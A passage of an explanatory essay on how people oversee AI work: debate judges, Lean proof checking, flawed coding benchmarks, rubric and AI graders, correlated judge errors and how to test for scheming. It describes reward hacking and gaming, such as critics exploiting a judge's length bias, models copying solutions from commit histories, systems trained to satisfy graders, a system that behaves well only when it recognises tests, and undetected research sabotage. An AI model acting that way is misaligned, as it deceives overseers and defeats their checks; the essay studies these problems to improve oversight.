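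This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem, but it could stop a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

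An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Replies may help more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, because a critic trained to win is more likely to make misleading objections, which the solver can then answer.

### What the judge still has to decide

Debate lowers the need for judgement when it leads to something the judge can check. It took experience to spot the weakness in the "/safedir" program, but much less to understand it once the critic had described it. A quotation from a hidden story or an input that makes a program fail has a similar effect. In these cases the AI does the hard part, deciding where to look, and the judge can settle the smaller question that remains by reading or testing.

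The judge still has to do the checking. The gpt-oss judge mostly repeated what its critic said, and people who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong ones. Training judges to check before deciding might correct this.

When an argument contains nothing the judge can check, debate only changes what the judge has to decide. Someone who knows no Lojban can compare how confident and consistent two explanations of its grammar are, but they are then judging the explanations rather than the grammar, and a skilled debater can make a false explanation sound as good as a true one.

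Overseers also need judgement when the two sides agree on the facts. Two AI debaters could have set out the case for and against Bun's unsafe code, but Sumner would still have had to decide whether the trade-off was worth making. These experiments can't show whether debate improves such decisions, because all the debate tests used questions with an answer key.

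## Replacing judgement with checks a machine can run

A judge who has heard a debate still has to decide which side is right, but some tools replace that kind of decision with an automatic check. A proof checker, for example, accepts or rejects a mathematical argument, and its verdict is the same whoever runs it and whatever they think of the argument. But somebody first has to choose what to check, and that choice can take as much judgement as the decision the check replaces.

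### A proof that nobody needs to follow

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge published no paper setting out the argument, only code for Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step.

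The code runs to 17 million lines. At ten lines a minute, the pace assumed earlier for the Bun change, one reading would take about 28,000 hours, or almost 14 years of full-time work. The reader would also need to be a formidable number theorist. Yet one day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in the proof. They relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before:

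1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checking program?

Software answered the last three questions. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that the theorem matched the intended statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped find the proof. This connection hardly matters here, because anyone can repeat the checks with the published scripts, but it would make a human-style review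 harder to trust.

Only the first question needed mathematicians, and they had answered it in advance. The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not word it to suit the proof.

The checker closes the whole gap on whether the theorem is true, even for somebody who knows no number theory, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, and the 22 November draft runs to 265 pages but still assumes thirteen intermediate claims without proof. An overseer who only has to decide whether to rely on the result doesn't need the guide.

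Ordinary written proofs have no such shortcut. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person and posted on the same day as Alpöge's. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, but if they had found none, mathematicians would still have had to follow the argument to be sure it was correct.

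### A provable statement that misses the claim

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Take the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. One way to put this is that however large a whole number n you choose, some larger number p is prime and so is p + 2. In symbols, where ∧ means "and":

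∀n ∃p (p > n ∧ p is prime ∧ p + 2 is prime)

Now suppose somebody replaces the first "and" with "if … then", written →:

∀n ∃p (p > n → (p is prime ∧ p + 2 is prime))

The second version looks much like the first, but choosing p = 0 proves it in one line. Zero is never greater than n, and in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof checker would correctly accept this proof because the statement is true, but the statement has nothing to do with twin primes.

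A reader can catch the mistake by trying the same wording on a claim known to be false, for example by replacing p + 2 with p + 1. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes. The correct wording therefore becomes false after the change, but the faulty wording still has its one-line proof.

Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof, but it still takes expertise. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, likewise says of the Riemann proof that formalisation does not make human scrutiny redundant. The experts must also read the definitions behind the statement, because a wrong definition of "prime" would do as much damage as a wrong arrow in the statement itself.

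A system trained to produce accepted proofs would earn the same reward for the faulty twin-prime theorem as for the real one, with much less effort. If it also wrote its own statements, training would favour easy ones. The remedy is to have someone other than the prover set the statement before the work starts, then to list the axioms the proof uses and run a second checker on it. This works only for questions that people can state formally, and nobody knows how to write "the amount of unsafe code in Bun is acceptable" as a theorem.

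### Code that passes its tests but not review

Software tests are a weaker check. A test compares a program's output on a chosen input with the expected output, so it shows nothing about other inputs. Bun's test suite, for example, missed 19 regressions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with people's judgements. For its *Research Update* (2025), it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated those four needed 26 minutes of further work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had got the main function wrong.

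METR (2026) had four maintainers, the engineers who decide what goes into a project, review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from Python projects. The maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 points below the test score.

Judgement that the tests missed explains only part of that difference. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their own projects' past decisions, about a third of the time. METR therefore divided the merge rates by 0.68, so that a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would count as 50%. The adjusted difference was 24.2 points. At that rate, an organisation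 that merged every AI change that passed the tests would merge roughly twice as many as its maintainers would approve.

Even the 24 points overstate how much depends on taste. Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the reported problem or breaking other code, and better tests could have caught many of those faults. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons can shift as models improve. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. The next model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on quality.

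The 24 points measure how much an overseer of those models would have missed by relying on the tests alone. They are not a limit on what AI can do. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor could respond to comments. METR also expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set.

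In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never gave, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests also checked work that the task didn't describe. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

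METR found only one problem in 27 where the tests had rejected a change that the maintainers would have accepted, so faulty rejections are probably much rarer outside the hard problems that OpenAI selected.

A test with an unstated requirement also rewards models for remembering their training data, which isn't the ability it is meant to measure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Other models had seen the original fixes in training and could reproduce them from memory.

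OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%. For 9.4% of tasks, the main fault they found was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. That leaves about 25% with faults that should make an honest pass harder, yet the best models passed 80.3% of all tasks. Some of those passes must therefore have been on tasks with strict tests or misleading instructions, whether through good guesses or other means. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

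Repeated attempts make an imperfect check weaker. If a test suite accepts 2% of bad solutions, a single bad solution will probably fail, but if a system submits 50 unrelated ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever passed.

Tests spare the reviewer from working out whether the code behaves correctly in the cases they cover. The person who writes the tests chooses those cases, often to confirm one particular fix. A reviewer with an hour to review an agent's change might do better to start with the tests than with the code, and ask what a lazy solution could get wrong and still pass. The agent should not be able to see those tests or look up the answer.

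### Writing down what a maintainer would reject

A written rubric can check things that tests can't. It lists the criteria a good answer must meet, and a person or an AI marks each one. The coding company Cognition uses this method in its FrontierCode benchmarks to predict whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task turning their standards into criteria. A change scores zero if it fails a "blocker", a criterion that must be met before a merge. Other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the score.

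In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through it and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same message either way, so a test of the program's output can't detect the difference. But if somebody later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line would go to the file. The maintainer made this flaw a blocker. A grader without the maintainer's foresight can now check for it, although another maintainer might have let the code pass.

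Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers than the previous version. Some cover requirements the instructions don't state, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The new tasks are also larger, so the stricter criteria explain only part of the drop. The 45.5% is an average score, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

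In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Its audits often found subtle faults in the merged changes, including a security vulnerability. Maintainers had missed these faults in ordinary review, but people who spent dozens of hours on the same change, with AI help, could find them. Reviewers therefore probably miss some faults because they lack time rather than judgement.

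Writing a rubric takes forty hours, far longer than most reviews, so it would be wasteful for a single decision. If a review takes an hour, the rubric saves time only after about 40 uses, though it is worth writing for fewer if mistakes are serious. Rubrics suit Cognition because it runs every model on each task many times.

### How well AI graders apply the criteria

Cognition uses ordinary tests where it can and an AI grader for softer qualities such as readability. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that grading by rubric is subjective. They report 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that the grading accepted) than SWE-Bench Pro. But this is the company's own figure and covers the whole system, including the tests, so it doesn't show how closely the AI grader agrees with a maintainer about style.

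OpenAI's second audit compared AI agents and experienced engineers more directly, on a different job. Both sorted faulty benchmark tasks into set categories, and their choices overlapped in 74% of cases. A researcher made the final decision on the agents' side, and the engineers could consult the agents' analysis after forming a view, so agreement between fully independent graders might be lower. They disagreed most about tests that covered too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. An AI grader with the same weakness would be too lenient on tests that let bad work pass.

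Agreement is harder where nobody has written adequate criteria, as on fuzzy tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes two tests of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to check, as people do when they write rubrics and tests. On this evidence, AI can apply many checks, but people are still needed to design good ones, at least for METR's purposes.

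A system trained against an AI grader can also learn to exploit the grader's biases, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did by writing longer critiques. FrontierCode has its contributors look for such weaknesses before using a rubric. Each one tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy or adversarial programmer might, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. They also ask Cognition's own agent, Devin, for new ways to cheat.

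These trials find only the tricks that somebody thinks of in advance, and a system in training may discover others. An organisation that relies on a rubric should therefore have experts mark a random sample of the work without seeing the grader's scores. If the grader's scores keep rising while the experts' marks stay flat, the system is getting better at satisfying the rubric but not at the job.

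## Testing whether what remains is judgement

Overseers who have plenty of time, a good search tool, an AI critic and a set of automatic checks will still get some cases wrong. Attributing these errors to a lack of judgement doesn't explain what caused them.

Suppose overseers with every available tool decide 80% of cases correctly and the reference is 90%. At least five things could explain the 10-point gap, and each has its own test.

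| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Give experts the same tools and time | The experts do better |
| Too little practice | Tell overseers the right answer after each case, then test them on new cases | Their accuracy rises |
| Failure to recognise the AI's errors | Compare how often they reject its wrong answers and its right ones | The two rates are close |
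| No agreed criteria | Have several experts judge the same cases separately | The experts often disagree |
| Different values | Ask what will happen and, separately, whether that is acceptable | People agree about what will happen but not about whether to accept it |

### Expertise, practice and telling right from wrong

If experts with the same tools score 87%, expertise accounts for 7 of the 10 points, and an organisation could hire or train people to recover them. But experts have both knowledge and judgement. To separate the two, a researcher could give another group of ordinary overseers a briefing with all the facts the experts relied on. If this group scored 85%, then 5 of the 7 points would come from knowledge that a briefing can supply, and the other 2 from skill in using it.

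A test of practice needs a comparison group that does the same number of cases without learning the answers, because familiarity with the task can help by itself. The DeepMind fact-checking experiment, where raters improved with experience, had no such group.

To test whether overseers can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, we need to know how often they reject each kind, since anyone can catch more errors by rejecting more answers. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read three paragraphs rejected more of the wrong answers than people who read the full article (about 81% against 74%), but they also rejected more of the right ones (16% against 9%). The difference between the two rates was about 65 points in both groups, so the paragraphs seem to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw an AI-written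 explanation were worse at this, with a difference of less than 40 points.

Agreement among overseers is a poor substitute for this test. Shi and colleagues checked whether their raters agreed more on questions they got right than on questions they got wrong. Agreement scored 64% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and both AI models' stated confidence scored higher.

### When experts disagree

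An overseer can't be expected to match a standard that experts don't share. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so persuasion within a pair could not inflate the measured agreement.

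Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected from chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Agreement reached 77% when the team also kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Some of the original disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, which is easily fixed.

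An overseer who matched 77% of these labels would be doing as well as another expert, so 77% is the practical ceiling and it would be wrong to blame the remaining 23 points on poor judgement. The team reached this figure partly by leaving out cases where researchers were unsure or saw little difference, and those may be the cases where an overseer most needs guidance. It is unclear how much the discussion itself contributed. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists as an open question whether discussion, pooling or more time to reflect makes people's ratings a better guide for training AI.

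Experts can also disagree with themselves. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. The researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used only that clinician's weighting of the test scores, applied the same way every time, so much of what looked like poor judgement was inconsistency. An organisation can check for this by giving overseers some of the same cases twice, a few weeks apart.

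People can accept the same facts and still disagree. Two engineers might both expect Bun's unsafe code to cause three memory faults a year and save two months of work, yet differ over whether that is acceptable. No tool can close this gap, because there is no single reference to measure their answers against. Averaging the answers can hide the disagreement, since a mean rating of three out of five can come from a group who all chose three or from a group split evenly between one and five. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems, arguing that one moderate answer can hide several clusters of opinion based on incompatible values.

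### Where practice produces good judgement

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other experts whose intuitions are often right. They wrote their article to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. Both think expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

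Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead don't meet the first condition, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein add that experts' confidence is a bad guide to their accuracy, because it depends much more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. An expert can also be skilled at only some parts of a job. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

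The same unevenness is likely among overseers of AI. A code reviewer learns within minutes whether a program compiles and perhaps within weeks whether it crashes, but may never learn whether a rejected design would have been easier to maintain. Years of experience should therefore make the reviewer's sense of what will crash more trustworthy than their sense of good design, even if they feel equally certain of both.

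Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he predicted. Oversight could produce a milder version of this problem. A company that investigates only the cases its reviewers flag will confirm many of their suspicions but never discover what they missed, and the reviewers will come to overestimate their skill.

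This makes the test of practice harder to interpret. If feedback doesn't improve overseers' accuracy, they may lack some ability, or the job may contain no reliable cues for anyone to learn. If experts do no better than novices even after long practice with good feedback, the job probably lacks such cues.

### Fuzzy tasks that people get wrong together

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that people systematically misjudge some important tasks. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to oversee. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the criteria. They worry about tasks where human reviewers tend to approve the same wrong answers, so adding more reviewers doesn't help.

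Their main concern is a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to use. The researchers would have to estimate how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. They can't find out by giving it power and watching what it does, so they must rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to decide what the proxies show. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people, and a detector catches it 95% of the time. This might be good evidence about a larger model that became deceptive in some other way, or almost no evidence at all, and researchers have no agreed procedure for deciding which.

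*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that experience may not improve such decisions, because feedback on them is seldom both direct and safe. A harmless test reveals little about how a system would behave with real power, and a realistic test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts can be wrong together, and give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely believed that an invisible substance carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory went against it, so the example also shows that experts can recover when they get good feedback. This suggests that the problem is partly a lack of feedback and not entirely a fixed limit on human judgement. The example is also indirect evidence, since none of the physicists were overseeing AI. Bowkis and colleagues also raise a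 concern specific to AI. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful, because much safety research consists of ordinary experiments and people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, since the main way to evaluate an idea there is to think about it. But experimental work can also be hard to check. In a study by Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors had AI tools and 90 minutes per project, but did not distinguish sound research from sabotaged research significantly better than chance.

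Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study the question on tasks with known answers. Researchers could use tasks that experts find easy to judge but other people find hard, which is a form of sandwiching. They could also use research problems that scientists solved after an AI model's training ended, so that the model cannot recall the solution. Either method would show whether a tool improves people's verdicts on fuzzy work, but not whether it would also do so on questions that nobody can yet answer.

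### Ten passed tests and one shared flaw

Bowkis and colleagues consider combining evidence another especially important fuzzy task. They imagine ten research papers that each give some reason to think a new AI system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong, they all fail together. The overall conclusion can then be badly overconfident even if each paper is sound given its assumptions.

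The effect can be very large. Suppose that 10% of new systems are unsafe, that a safe system passes every test, and that an unsafe one has a 20% chance of passing any given test. If m is the chance that an unsafe system passes all the tests, then for a system that has passed them all

chance that it is unsafe = 0.1m ÷ (0.1m + 0.9)

With n tests whose errors are independent, m is 0.2ⁿ. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets every unsafe system pass, for example because the system can recognise tests and behave well during them. If the flaw is absent, an unsafe system passes each test one time in nine. Its overall chance of passing any single test is still 20%, but m becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ.

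| Tests passed | Chance of being unsafe, independent errors | Chance of being unsafe, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 226 | 1 in 82 |
| 5 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 91 |
| 10 | 1 in 88 million | 1 in 91 |

An overseer who wrongly assumes the tests are independent will think that ten passed tests have made the risk negligible, when it is still more than 1%. The overseer can't detect this mistake from the error rate of each test, which is 20% in both columns. After the second test, more tests of the same kind barely reduce the risk. One more test that also misses 20% of unsafe systems, but doesn't share the flaw, would reduce it from 1 in 91 to about 1 in 450.

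The arithmetic is easy, but somebody must first think of the flaw and estimate how likely it is, which takes judgement. Kahneman and Klein note that evidence that is both flimsy and redundant tends to make people overconfident in such judgements. They recommend a premortem, in which members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. A team that relies on ten passed tests could imagine that the system turned out to be unsafe, and ask how it passed all ten.

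Shared errors are already measurable in panels of AI judges, which many developers use to rate other AI systems' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the size of a panel as the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models given two styles of instruction each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. This figure describes how much averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does measure accuracy, and reports that when all the judges in its panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent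 judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

### An AI that chose experiments better than experts

If people's judgement is limited, AI might supply some of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of judgement, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI model under test described each experiment in words. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results, so the tested model's programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip.

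Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard. The experts used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A model that reached the experts' result in half the computing time would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and most of the difference was salary.

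Choosing the next experiment means deciding what to check, which is judgement in the sense used here, so AI can exercise at least some judgement. But the problems had features that make good judgement easier to learn. Scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes, and the score reliably measured success. These features are close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a human expert, and fuzzy tasks usually lack them.

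Jaffe and Sherburn tried removing this advantage on four of the problems by hiding the scores and how they were calculated. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores, and might have lost as much efficiency without them.

The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the outcome varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This matters because oversight often consists entirely of deciding what the evidence shows. The benchmark gave every participant a problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose problems worth solving. The researchers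 found no truly new ideas in the 540 AI submissions they classified or in the experts' submissions, so invention does not explain the difference between the models and the experts.

On *TASTE*, which does concern what is worth doing, AI models still trailed people. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 scored close to chance on *TASTE*, although it roughly matched the best experts on those four *TasteVal* problems. Like Kahneman and Klein's auditors, a model can apparently be expert at one part of a job and not at another. But the comparison is imperfect because *TasteVal* measures results, while *TASTE* measures agreement with experts. A model that saw a proposal's merits better than the experts did would lose marks on *TASTE*. Each model's *TASTE* score is also uncertain by about 10 points either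 way, because the test uses only 92 pairs of proposals.

### Using one AI to check another

An overseer who relies on an AI tool's judgement needs to know whether the tool makes the same mistakes as the system under review. The tool's overall accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose the tool and the system are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the tool will catch 90% of the system's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on about 6% of questions, and the tool will catch only 40% of the system's mistakes.

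The 0.56 comes from Hossain and colleagues, who found it among three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate as judges. Choosing a tool from another developer therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A tool related to the system it judges may also be biased in that system's favour. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour answers from related models even when people consider the answers equally good.

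Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the errors that judges share. For an overseer, the most important figure is the share of the system's mistakes that the tool catches. Estimating this to within about 10 points takes roughly 100 mistakes, which means 1,000 cases if the system is wrong on 10% of them. The trusted answers must not come from the system or the tool, and the check needs repeating when either one changes. The check can't detect a system that behaves well on the trusted examples and badly elsewhere.

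Fuzzy tasks lack trusted answers. The best substitute is past cases whose outcomes are now known, which is another reason to collect finished research problems. If those are also unavailable, an organisation has no measured basis for relying on the tool, however good its reasoning looks.

People may be useful here because they err differently, even if they err more often. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between errors was 0.41 for a human group paired with a model and 0.60 for Sonnet paired with Gemini. The contrast may be greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, the three models are equivalent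 to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

### Who decides what people value

Some AI safety researchers argue that people are by definition the authority on human values, because something is a human value only if people hold it. On this view, if nobody would endorse an AI's action, even with plenty of time, good information and help in thinking it through, the action isn't in line with human values. These researchers accept that people often describe their values badly, contradict themselves or fail to see what a principle implies, but they argue that there is nowhere else to find out what people value.

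Critics reply that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that can predict such systems well enough could use the committee's predicted verdict without the committee ever meeting. They add that people's conclusions depend on the framing of the arguments and on what they happen to have read, so there may be no single correct verdict for better-informed people to reach. On this view, AI should learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement, instead of waiting for people to become consistent.

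The reply shows that a committee might not need to meet often, but it leaves the committee's authority intact. The prediction counts as right only because it matches what people would decide, and somebody has to compare it with real decisions to know that it does. Values also change, so the comparison has to be repeated. The work could be modest, however. If an AI normally predicts 98% of a committee's verdicts correctly, having the committee decide 500 random cases a year would very probably reveal a fall to 94%.

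An AI's judgements may match the average person's well and still be flawed. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests AI on executives' decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated with human evaluators' scores more closely than the evaluators' scores did with one another. Yet the AI judge overrated the best models, underrated the worst and missed the variety in people's opinions. A committee checking predictions should therefore ask whether they reproduce both its majority vote and its members' disagreements.

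*Justice After Identity* treats people's preferences as evidence that doesn't settle the matter, because a majority can prefer something that places a serious burden on a minority. If that is right, the committee's verdict could be unjust even if it were predicted perfectly, and the overseer would have to weigh the reasons for the verdict as well as how many people support it.

Even if people have the final say on values, that doesn't give them special authority over facts. Bun's users can say how many crashes they would tolerate in exchange for faster development, but they are not the best source on how many crashes the unsafe code will cause. Most decisions about whether to accept an AI's work involve both kinds of question. Asking them separately would let an organisation use the most accurate forecaster, human or AI, for the factual questions and reserve its overseers' time for questions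 about values.
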